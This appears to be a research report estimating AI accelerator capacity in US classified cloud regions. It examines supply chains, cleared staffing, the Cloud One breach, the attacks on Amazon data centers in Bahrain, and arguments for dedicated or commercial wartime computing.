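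### Compared with the world's AI chips

The classified stock is small next to the commercial one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That total may be in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI often converts different models into that unit before adding them up. Either way, today's estimate of 20,000 H100s would be about 0.1% of the world total.

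The choice between counting physical chips and counting H100-equivalents matters more for Amazon's plans, because the new chips are much faster than an H100. The 100,000 GPUs for classified work would be 0.5% of 20.2 million physical chips, but 1.2% to 2% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If Amazon filled all 1.3 gigawatts with Blackwell Ultras or Rubins, those chips would be 2% to 3% of the total by number and 8% to 9% by computing power. The government's actual share will be smaller, because these percentages compare future chips with a past total. By the time Amazon finishes, the world will have many more accelerators, including the other 1.9 million or so that Amazon plans to add in 2027 and 2028.

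Such a small stock is also hard to detect in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of whom it could not identify. Chips in Amazon's Secret region should mostly be among the 15.7 million, because Amazon bought them and Epoch AI would count them as Amazon's. The Pentagon's own clusters are more likely to be among the 3.36 million.

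Records of who owns the chips don't show where they are. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers identified sites that hold only about 15% of the world's chips, or roughly 3 million. The survey covered facilities big enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so it would not have included a few hundred GPUs in a locked room. The world total is rounded to the nearest 100,000 chips, which is five times the 20,000 GPUs that may be in classified regions today.

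The table gives the estimates by status. "High" confidence means a company has published the number, and "low" means the range depends mainly on assumptions.

| Capacity | Status | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators in classified regions, December 2026 | Installed | A few hundred to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, most plausibly 9,000 to 22,000 | Low |
| The Pentagon's Secret and Top Secret computing through JWCC | Ordered | Equivalent to 2,000 to 5,000 GPUs running all year, with a limit of 20,000 to 30,000 | Low for the range, moderate for the limit |
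| Amazon and Nvidia's AI factories for IL6 and above | Announced, probably for 2027 and 2028 | 100,000 GPUs, or 250,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents | High for the number of GPUs, low for the dates |
| Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts for all government regions | Announced | 0.9 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, including unclassified capacity | Moderate for the total, low for any classified share |
| The Pentagon's AI Arsenal | Requested, apparently without funding so far | Up to 260,000 to 380,000 GPUs, or about 1 million H100-equivalents | Low |

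## What classified regions share with the commercial cloud

An accelerator in a Secret region probably came from the same factory as one that a bank rents, and commercial engineers wrote most of the software on both. DISA's separation rules cover a classified region's rooms, servers, networks and administrators, but much of what happens before the hardware arrives, and much of what surrounds the building, can still be shared across the company.

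Public information about this sharing is uneven. Outsiders can trace the hardware supply chain fairly well as far as the cloud company. They know about staffing largely because of a scandal at Microsoft, and they know very little about where the classified halls are.

### From the chip factory to a classified rack

Amazon's expansion plan includes Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes its two large pieces of silicon, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. No other company offers advanced packaging, the step that joins the silicon to its memory on a shared base, at a scale comparable to TSMC's.

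These accelerators use a fast, stacked type of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Each Blackwell Ultra has eight stacks, so a rack of 72 needs 576. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the chips on boards, build the servers and racks, and test them. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU have a similar supply chain, with TSMC and the same memory makers.

| Stage | Who does it | Does a military unit differ? |
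|---|---|---|
| Making the silicon | TSMC, with ASML's machines | No known difference |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No known difference |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | No known difference |
| Building servers and racks | Contract manufacturers | Probably not, though a cloud company could order a separate batch |
| Assigning the hardware to a region | The cloud company | Probably the first difference |
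| Installation | Cleared or escorted workers | Yes, because of DISA's rules on rooms, networks and dedicated machines |

Nvidia does not advertise a military version of its data center GPUs, and DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be a close copy of the commercial one. The first difference between a GPU meant for the government and one meant for commercial customers is therefore probably an entry in the cloud company's own inventory. If Amazon's 100,000 government GPUs are part of its order for 2 million, one in 20 will go to the government, and those chips need not differ from the rest.

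The companies don't disclose when they decide where a server will go. They could decide when they place the order, or when the finished rack is already in a warehouse. For security, NIST, the US standards agency, suggests hiding a component's end use from suppliers, for example through "blind buys", so that a spy in a factory can't tell which units are worth tampering with.

Production in the United States doesn't change this much. TSMC began making Blackwell silicon in Arizona in 2025, but the plant also serves commercial customers, and at first the silicon had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A separate military line is possible. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make advanced chips for the military and other agencies. If an accelerator maker used this program for government orders, military units would differ from commercial ones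 starting at the first stage of production. There seems to be no public sign that anyone has done so for a classified cloud region.

### Rules on suppliers

The best-known hardware rules for JWCC vendors come from federal law and mostly ban particular suppliers. Section 889 of the 2019 defense policy law bars agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. With some exceptions, it also bars agencies from contracting with a company that relies on this equipment, even if the company uses it only in work for other customers.

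The second part of the ban applies to Amazon's ordinary business as well as its Secret regions, so a rule originally meant to protect government systems makes the commercial and classified supply chains more alike.

Another ban will take effect on December 23, 2027. It restricts government purchases of products and services containing chips from the Chinese processor maker SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. None of them makes the main chips in an Nvidia accelerator, but a server also contains many cheap chips that control its fans, power and storage. The ban starts about two weeks after JWCC's second option year would end, so it will matter mainly for the successor contract.

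The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier from sensitive computing contracts as a supply chain risk, the label it gave Anthropic. For custom military chips, such as those in some weapons, Pentagon policy calls for suppliers the department has accredited. Nvidia GPUs are off-the-shelf products, so the policy doesn't require a special production line for them.

JWCC adds a right to check on subcontractors. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021) makes the vendor responsible for quality control, and if DISA finds a fault at a subcontractor, it asks the vendor to fix it. It is unclear how far up the supply chain this right extends. Foxconn may build servers for all of Amazon's regions under a general purchasing agreement, in which case it might not count as a JWCC subcontractor.

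DISA's approvals also build on NIST's security controls, which call for a plan to manage supply chain risks. Such a plan would probably be the best document for finding where military and commercial hardware diverge, but the vendors don't normally publish theirs.

### Cleared operators and commercial engineers

DISA allows foreign staff at IL2, excludes them at IL5 and requires cleared US citizens at IL6 and above. Oracle's $88 million Cloud One contract with the Air Force covers IL5, IL6 and Top Secret and runs until December 7, 2028, according to Nextgov's *Oracle books $88M Air Force Cloud One contract*. Oracle's offer includes national security regions operated by cleared US citizens.

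The cleared operators can't do everything themselves. A large cloud has hundreds of services, and the developers of a service usually understand it best. Most of these developers have no clearance, and some live abroad.

Suppose a driver fault makes a group of accelerators in a Secret region stop responding. A cleared operator sees the error and checks whether the details reveal anything classified. She then describes the fault to the commercial team from an ordinary computer outside the region. An engineer on that team reproduces it on a commercial server, writes a fix and tests it. The fix enters the region by the same controlled route as any other update, and the operator installs it.

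The engineer never works on the Secret network, but his code now runs on it, so the region depends on him even though he wouldn't be on a list of its administrators. Vendors also have a reason to keep the hardware the same in the commercial and classified regions, because an engineer can't easily reproduce a fault on a machine he doesn't have.

The number of people who work on the classified side is unknown. Amazon and Microsoft advertise jobs that require an existing Top Secret clearance, often with a polygraph test, but they don't publish totals. It is also unclear how many cleared employees split their time between classified and commercial regions. Some probably do, since keeping a specialist idle between faults would waste scarce skills.

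### Microsoft's digital escorts

The clearest evidence that the two sides of this boundary share staff is a July 2025 ProPublica report that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. US citizens with clearances, whom Microsoft called "digital escorts", supervised them remotely. The arrangement was about a decade old and had helped Microsoft win federal cloud business without hiring a separate workforce for it.

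An engineer in China would open a request for a task, such as fixing a bug or changing a firewall. An escort in the United States accepted the request and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer supplied the commands, and the escort entered them into the government system. The engineer therefore had no direct access, which is how Microsoft reconciled the practice with the Pentagon's limits on foreign staff.

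The weak point was that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they were watching. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but "really can't tell". A single contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

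ProPublica reported on unclassified systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, whose data includes material that directly supports military operations. It did not show that escorts worked for engineers in China on Secret or Top Secret clouds. It also did not show that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data or plant malicious code, though an escort might not have noticed a skilled attacker.

Microsoft said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data and that it had told the government about the process. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon. The plan described escorts for staff who lacked the right screening but didn't mention China or foreign engineers, so an official could have approved it without realising that the escorted staff included foreign engineers.

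The changes came quickly:

- **July 2025:** Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of similar arrangements.
- **August 2025:** Hegseth said the use of Chinese nationals on Pentagon clouds was over. He sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit of the program and began a separate government investigation.
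- **September 2025:** The Pentagon's updated cloud rules banned vendors from using staff in adversary countries. They also required escorts to understand the technology they supervise and vendors to keep detailed logs of the work.
- **December 2025:** Congress put a ban on access from China and other adversary countries into the annual defense policy law.

By setting standards for escorts, the September rules imply that engineers in friendlier countries can still work this way on some unclassified systems.

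These measures deal with people who give commands to a running system and have less effect on people who write its software. In August 2025, ProPublica reported that a team in China had for years maintained a version of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that customers install on their own machines. Software from such a team can reach a government server without a video call or an escort. A classified region scans and tests incoming code, but a well-hidden flaw can survive both. It is not publicly known how much of the code in Secret and Top Secret regions comes from engineers abroad.

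The IL6 rules would make digital escorting much harder at the Secret level, because administrators there can't work from the company's ordinary office network. A cleared operator could in theory still read commands from one screen and type them on another. Public information about the other three JWCC vendors is incomplete even for unclassified systems. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked about digital escorts, and Oracle didn't respond.

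### Classified halls on commercial campuses

DISA's rules let a company put a data hall for Secret workloads among commercial servers, but they don't show whether any company has done so at a particular site.

Amazon's first cloud for the CIA, the best-documented early case, suggests the opposite. The journalist Frank Konkel described it in The Atlantic in 2014 as "a public cloud built on private premises", behind the intelligence agencies' own firewall. His description doesn't establish where Amazon put the regions that followed.

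County building files may show a data center's floor area, and air permits may list its diesel generators, but neither has to include what kind of data the servers will hold. Amazon has often applied for permits through a subsidiary called Vadata, and a company that leases space may not appear on the building's permits. An internal Amazon list of data centers, which WikiLeaks published in 2018, included a leased site where the company used the name "Vandalay Industries" on badges, apparently a reference to the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

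The economics suggest that some sharing is likely. Today's classified data centers are estimated to have 1 megawatt of GPUs each. Even with ordinary servers added, that would be a small load on a campus with 100 megawatts or more. A company could secure one hall there and use the existing power lines, generators and guards, whereas a separate site would need its own for much less computing.

Larger projects may justify a separate campus. Amazon's 100,000 GPUs for Secret work and above would need 200 to 300 megawatts, which would be enough to justify one if Amazon puts most of them in one place. A company might also prefer a separate site to keep commercial customers, visitors and construction crews at a distance.

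Classified and commercial data halls can depend on the same fiber and power networks even when they are miles apart. Encrypted Secret traffic may travel through a telephone company's ordinary fiber, and most sites need electricity from the regional grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which cut demand on the grid by roughly 1,500 megawatts. Whether any of those data centers contained classified halls is unknown.

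Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. If a Secret hall used a commercial campus's transformers, its locked doors and separate network would not protect it from an attack on them. The hall could have its own backup supply, but the companies don't publish such details for their classified halls.

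### Private data centers on military land

The reverse case, private data centers on military land, is better documented. The Pentagon is leasing land on bases to private companies for data centers that may have no military customers. Federal law lets the armed services lease land they don't currently need for at least its market value, in cash or in kind. The company typically finances and owns the building and sells the computing to whomever it likes.

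In October 2025, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centers. The Army is interested too. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, reported in June that a call for ideas from industry had drawn 200 proposals and that the Army was going ahead with data centers. (The call also covered other things, including manufacturing, so there weren't 200 proposals for data centers.)

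Such sites could be far larger than today's classified regions. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits defined a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. At the usual one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 100 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them, more than the highest estimate for all the accelerators in US classified regions today, about 90,000. Counting every chip on a base as military could therefore double the total if the base had one commercial tenant of that size.

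Members of Congress objected in July 2026, mainly over resources. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, called AI data centers "extraordinary consumers of both energy and water" and questioned whether they belonged on bases, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Mike Levin, also a California Democrat, said they weren't right for every community, but his larger complaint was that Hegseth and the Pentagon had not properly briefed Congress.

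Garamendi proposed amendments to the House version of the annual defense bill. Lawmakers wanted the Pentagon to brief Congress before construction on how a project would affect nearby communities, and to publish annual reports on the effects of its data centers. Reports on power use could give outsiders a rough upper limit on the number of accelerators at each site. But the proposals, as Raw Story describes them, would not require the Pentagon to disclose how many chips a site holds or who uses them.

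The objections concern water, electricity and consultation, and they would apply even to a data center that handled no military data. Some tenants may handle such data. A base could buy services from its tenant like any other customer, or it might accept them in place of part of the rent. A single building on military land could then hold a commercial cloud with a classified enclave inside it, and a reader could not tell the enclave's size from the lease alone.

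### The Cloud One breach

A breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared computing platform, showed the risk of having many military systems depend on common management software. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters on November 27, reported that workers had discovered the intrusion during an upgrade within about the previous month. The discovery caused disruption across the platform.

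Cloud One combines services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. One of its applications collects air defense radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. Stone and Satter could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything, so the hackers may not have reached either application.

Reuters reported that the intruders gained access to Cloud One's "control plane", the software that creates a cloud's servers, changes their settings and controls who may use them. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the control plane to a television remote and said that someone with access to it could easily reach the applications within the system.

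None of the reports specifies the Impact Levels of the breached systems. According to KSL's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance and had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems. If that is right, the breach was limited to unclassified systems at IL5 or below. It could still have involved sensitive material, because IL5 includes unclassified systems for commanding forces. Scripps News' *Air Force cloud breach may have exposed sensitive military information* (2026) emphasized that possibility more.

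The reassurance comes from one unnamed person, and the Air Force has refused to discuss specific systems. Rajic was unconvinced, arguing that personnel and logistics data are useful to an adversary. She also asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could reach the rest so easily. But easy access to an unclassified platform is only weak evidence that hackers could reach a Secret one, because the Secret version must run on a closed network.

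Cloud One also handles classified work, as Oracle's contract for IL5, IL6 and Top Secret services shows. Its classified parts may use copies of the same management software. The public reports don't describe how the hackers got in. If they used a flaw in that software, the classified copy could have the same flaw, although they would still need a way to reach it. If they used a stolen password or a badly configured account, the classified side might not have been exposed in the same way.

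It is also unclear whether any of the four cloud companies was at fault. The control plane may have been software that the Air Force and its contractors built on top of the commercial clouds. Microsoft declined to comment to DefenseScoop, and Amazon, Google and Oracle did not reply before publication.

The Associated Press source dated the intrusion to early 2026, so the Air Force apparently missed it for at least six months. It is hard to assign responsibility for that period because the date Cloud One changed contractors is unclear. A Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company took over as main contractor in May under a $454.9 million contract, while Stone and Satter wrote that it replaced SAIC in 2025. If the handover was in May 2026, the hackers got in while SAIC was the main contractor, and the intrusion was discovered after Leidos took over.

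Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, said the service should detect such an intrusion within minutes. He pressed for continuous monitoring of Cloud One before he resigned in 2021, and has since criticised the service for not keeping up with the monitoring.

### The attack on Amazon in Bahrain

The war with Iran showed that military use of a commercial cloud, or even the belief that the military uses it, can put civilian customers in danger. On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage, power loss, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. One of the sites was in Bahrain, where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters.

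Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. No public evidence shows that Secret or Top Secret work ran there. Amazon's named classified regions are in the United States, and DISA normally allows sites abroad only on Defense Department premises. Some unclassified military work could have run at the site, directly or through a contractor, and so could work for allied governments. Iran also had an interest in presenting a commercial building as a military target.

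Whether the claim was true matters under the laws of war, which allow an attack on an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data center that serves both banks and an air force can meet that test, though the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. An outsider can't apply the test without knowing what runs inside the data center, and the customers whose data is there may not know either.

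Civilian apps and digital services in the United Arab Emirates reportedly had outages after drones hit Amazon's sites there (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). In April, the Revolutionary Guard threatened other US technology companies in the region, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

Iran claimed a second attack after a ceasefire collapsed in July. On July 21, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard said the Guard had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributed the claim to the Guard's Aerospace Force. Three days later, the Guard said it had targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Iran serang pusat data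 di Bahrain milik Amazon* (2026). Either the later claim concerned a different building or the first had exaggerated the damage.

The stated reason had changed by then. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the Guard called the July 21 attack a response to US strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Moving every military workload out of Bahrain would have addressed the accusation Iran made in March, but it might not have prevented an attack in retaliation for Darkhovin, because American ownership may have been enough to make the data center a target.

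## Moving capacity between commercial and military use

A "military accelerator" could mean a chip reserved for the military, a chip inside a classified enclave, or a chip doing military work at a given moment. These definitions give different totals because a company can reserve a chip long before moving it into an enclave, a chip in a Secret data hall can be idle, and military work can run on unreserved chips in an ordinary data center.

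### One rack under three definitions

Suppose a bank rents a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in an Amazon commercial hall until the end of August. On September 1, Amazon sets the rack aside for an Army task order. (JWCC's catalog excludes reservations, but an individual order may include one.) Workers move it to a Secret hall on October 1. The rack sits idle for a month while technicians test it and the Army waits for permission to operate its system. On November 1, the Army starts an image-recognition service on 48 of the GPUs.

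| Date | Reserved for the military | In a classified enclave | Doing military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| October | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| November | 72 | 72 | 48 |

On average over September, October and November, the rack counts as 72 reserved chips, about 48 chips in enclaves and about 16 chips doing military work.

If Amazon had moved the rack without an Army contract, hoping for future orders, the "reserved" column would be zero throughout. The State Department could then rent the other 24 GPUs in November, and they would be doing non-military work in a classified enclave. Military work also runs outside classified enclaves. If an Army office rents eight GPUs in an unclassified region for an afternoon, the last column rises by eight and the other two don't change.

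### Unclassified work in shared regions

Capacity can move between commercial and military use by several routes, which take from minutes to more than a year. The companies don't publish the times for classified halls, so those are rough guesses.

| Route | Time needed | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified military work in GovCloud or a commercial region | Minutes, once the approvals exist | Yes, in minutes |
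| New accelerators in an existing classified hall | Probably weeks to months after delivery | Possibly, after a security review |
| New accelerators in a new classified hall | Probably more than a year | Possibly, after a security review |
| Government priority on an order for chips | 10 or 15 working days for an answer, then the wait for delivery | The priority can end, but delivered chips stay |

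GovCloud, Amazon's region for unclassified government work, has both military and civilian customers, including federal, state and local agencies. At IL4, an Army office and a state health department could use the same server, either at the same time or one after the other. The stricter IL5 rules might require Amazon to reserve some servers for federal customers, but those servers could still run work for civilian federal agencies.

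Google goes further and hosts some sensitive unclassified government data in its commercial cloud, using software controls to separate customers. Chips there can run military workloads even though the data hall is not labeled for government use.

The customer can return this capacity as quickly as they acquired it. DISA's 2025 guide recommends deleting the encryption keys and then deleting the data in the normal way, which returns the storage to the provider for reuse without destroying any disks.

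Agencies short of classified computing may be tempted to move more work to unclassified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reported that intelligence agencies could use their unclassified networks for certain problems. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose classified information. If agencies did it, military use of commercial chips would rise without any change in the number of chips in enclaves.

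### Sending new hardware to a classified region

A company with an approved hall, spare power and enough cooling can install more racks. Many older halls probably lack the power or cooling for the newest chips. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines GPUs with a general-purpose processor, needs a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. By May 2026, the White House had approved a $9 billion request for the intelligence agencies, partly to pay for such facilities, and was redirecting another $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that even with the money, the agencies would face a significant delay because companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work.

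A company new to classified work also faces a circular requirement, because DISA will not authorise its cloud at IL6 until DCSA has cleared the facility, and DCSA cannot clear the facility until the company has a contract that requires clearance. A company avoids this if it already has a cleared facility for other work, or if it installs its equipment in a government building, where the Pentagon can award the contract first and approve the system before it goes into use. DISA's approval of a company's commercial cloud helps with the review of a private copy, but assessors still have to check the new hardware and location.

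An entire machine can also move from unclassified to classified work. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. Venado had opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on unclassified science, including a model that predicts how materials break. By August 28, 2025, less than seven months after the announcement, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on the classified network.

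That is probably close to a best case. Venado already belonged to a weapons laboratory with cleared staff and secure networks, and a laboratory official said in *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) that the plan had always been to move it. A commercial hall in Ohio would have none of these advantages. The move also shows that a list of unclassified machines can go out of date within a year. (Like NNSA's cloud, Venado is military only if nuclear weapons work counts.)

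### Returning a chip to commercial service

Whether an accelerator can leave a classified region depends mainly on its memory. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) separates volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, from memory that keeps them. To sanitize DRAM and SRAM, the two common volatile types, staff only need to disconnect all power, including any backup batteries. The contents are gone within 60 minutes. Staff must shred or burn most other solid-state memory.

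An accelerator's main memory is a form of DRAM, and the small, fast memory on the chip itself is mostly SRAM. The model and the Secret photographs in them would therefore disappear within an hour of someone unplugging the server. But the rest of the board usually has some flash memory for the chip's built-in software. Flash keeps its contents without power, so under the manual someone would have to destroy it, along with the server's solid-state drives.

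The manual has no entry for accelerators. For equipment with unfamiliar memory, it advises asking the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists the volatile memory in the product. Someone also has to review the equipment and formally declassify it before release. The manual applies to the NSA and its contractors, so a Secret region for the Army could have a different security office, which might decide differently.

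An accelerator that has held classified data could therefore probably return to commercial service, but a company may not think the required work is worthwhile. At $50,000 per GPU including the server, the 72-GPU rack would be worth $3.6 million when new, which is a good reason to do the work. After four or five years in a Secret hall, it would be worth far less, and the company might prefer to shred the boards. There seems to be no public record of how often hyperscalers do either.

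The rack that sat idle in October is an easier case. Under NSA's *Policy 6-22* (2019), which the agency has since replaced, unlabeled storage out of its original packaging took on the classification of its building, so guards would have had to treat the rack's empty drives as Secret. But the same policy did not require wiping unclassified storage that had never been part of a classified system and held no sensitive data. Amazon could plausibly have taken the rack back at any time before technicians connected it to the Secret network.

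These rules make it easier to put chips into an enclave than to take them out. The number of chips in enclaves will therefore tend to rise until old equipment reaches the end of its life, while the number doing military work can change hourly.

### Priority over commercial orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of commercial ones. The Commerce Department runs the rating system for industrial goods, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. DO-rated orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX-rated orders take precedence over both, according to *11.603 Procedures*, a section of the federal procurement rules.

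Suppose the Pentagon places a DO order for 1,000 eight-GPU servers with a manufacturer in Texas and wants them in 60 days. Under a Department of Commerce guide (2025), the manufacturer has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. It may not use a commercial customer's earlier order as a reason to refuse. If the two orders conflict, it must delay the commercial one, and the law protects it against claims from that customer. If it still can't meet the 60-day date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

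The manufacturer must then place rated orders with its own US suppliers for the parts it needs. Nvidia, in California, would have to fill the Pentagon's GPU orders before other customers' orders. But the system has no authority outside the United States, and TSMC makes most of the silicon in Taiwan. The Pentagon can use a rating to redirect chips that Nvidia already has or expects, including some from TSMC's Arizona plant, but not to make the Taiwanese factories produce more.

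A rating also doesn't provide a place to put the chips. If the Pentagon's Secret data halls have no spare power, 8,000 GPUs that arrive early will sit in a warehouse, reserved for the military but not installed in an enclave or in use.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon could use a rating to take over computing in a commercial region. The system covers services as well as goods, but a supplier may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. A hyperscaler could argue that it doesn't offer Secret computing on commercial servers.

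A rating is easy to cancel. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the Commerce Department can cancel it, or whoever placed the order can do so by written notice. Cancelling ends the preference for undelivered servers, but servers already in a Secret hall stay there, and the commercial customer has still been delayed by weeks.

Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, covered the Defense Production Act's role in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about access to a model rather than hardware. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for industrial base policy, wanted to use the Act's voluntary agreements to let companies work together on supply problems, or "essentially collude".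 He was talking about the defense industry in general, but a similar agreement among chip makers and cloud companies could let them plan jointly who would supply classified computing in a war.

A priority rating would be weak evidence that a chip is for military use. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries by defining national defense more and more broadly. Grabow is criticizing subsidies, but the same broad definition could let the government rate an order for an energy laboratory or a civilian agency.

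### Carroll's case against a stockpile

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants the Pentagon to prepare to use commercial chips in a crisis instead of buying enough of its own. In an opinion article for The Hill, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026), she argues that a military at war may need to retrain its AI models quickly as conditions change, which can take thousands of GPUs. If the Pentagon stockpiled GPUs in classified data centers, she argues, it would have to compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips that would sit idle between crises, and the stockpile might still be too small for a war with China.

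She proposes that under emergency conditions defined in advance, the military could temporarily run classified work in commercial data centers, using software controls instead of physical separation. The government would fund research to make this safe and would sign contracts ahead of time. Her model for the contracts is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency.

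Carroll says faster access to commercial GPUs could mean retraining an important model in days instead of weeks. She doesn't give a calculation, but the claim is plausible for a large job. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. At 40% of their advertised speed, 64 H100s would need 27 days, and 1,000 would need less than two days. For a smaller job, such as the Army's few hours of fine-tuning on 64 H100s, commercial chips would make little difference.

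The scarcity she describes is real. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip manufacturing was starting to limit the growth of AI computing, in a year when five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects. A commercial customer would probably have used a GPU that sits idle in a Secret hall.

Her proposal has forerunners. After scientists pooled supercomputers to study COVID-19, a federal council drew up a plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve. OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint* also compares this reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The Pentagon and the Army belong to the group working on the reserve, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The group has run a tabletop exercise, which is still far from running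 Secret work in a commercial data center.

Security is the hardest problem. Carroll acknowledges that software controls are not foolproof and that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centers. Her example of Google's software controls involves only unclassified data. Her plan would break almost all the IL6 separation rules unless the Pentagon rewrote them.

Under the rules on reuse, if Secret data reached a commercial server's solid-state drives, someone might have to shred them before the next customer could use the server. Each emergency could therefore leave the cloud company with thousands of drives to destroy. Carroll wants research into processing sensitive data without ever storing it permanently outside government control, which could avoid this. If a job stayed entirely in volatile memory, an hour without power would clear it, though the board's flash memory could still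 be a problem.

### The case for dedicated capacity

Supporters of dedicated capacity can argue first that it is more secure, because a Secret hall has protections against attackers that a commercial region doesn't have. The Pentagon is most likely to need extra capacity during a war with a capable enemy, which is also the worst time to rely on new software controls.

Guaranteed access is the second concern. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warned that military capabilities increasingly depend on companies' service agreements, and that national interests could become subordinate to commercial terms. JWCC reduces this risk by forbidding vendors to cut off service during a dispute. But the contract doesn't increase the supply of chips, and commercial providers already run short. Anthropic, for example, has at times had to limit use of its chatbot during peak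 hours. In a war over Taiwan, every customer might want more computing just as the supply of new chips stopped.

In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "strategic compute" that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control" (Lehane, 2026). He argued that AI models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. His best example is Venado, which allowed Los Alamos to run o3 on national security work because the hardware was already there. OpenAI would benefit if more government machines ran its models.

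Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Unlike oil, accelerators become less useful in storage. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found, a new system delivers about 2.4 times as much computing per watt as one from three years earlier. The chips in a reserve would therefore need regular replacement, which is presumably why Lehane included the word "refreshable".

Wartime demand supports both sides. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, says daily token volume rose 4,425% during the Iran war and peaked at 20 billion. That is over 20 times Stanley's figure of 894 million for agentic workflows, so the two probably cover different kinds of use, or one is a peak and the other an average. If each H100 processes 100 to 1,000 tokens per second, 20 billion tokens a day would take about 230 to 2,300 H100s.

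If the rise was from a normal day to the peak, use on a normal day was about 440 million tokens. Capacity built for the peak would be about 98% idle on a normal day, which is Carroll's objection to a stockpile. But a military that had built only for normal days would have needed 45 times its capacity when the war began, and it could not have closed that gap in 38 days by building a new data hall.

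Defense contractors, intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories could use idle capacity in peacetime and give it up in a crisis. They would need clearances and a way to pause their work, but their data could stay in a classified region. This would partly answer Carroll's objection without putting Secret work in commercial data halls, though these customers might also be busiest during a war.

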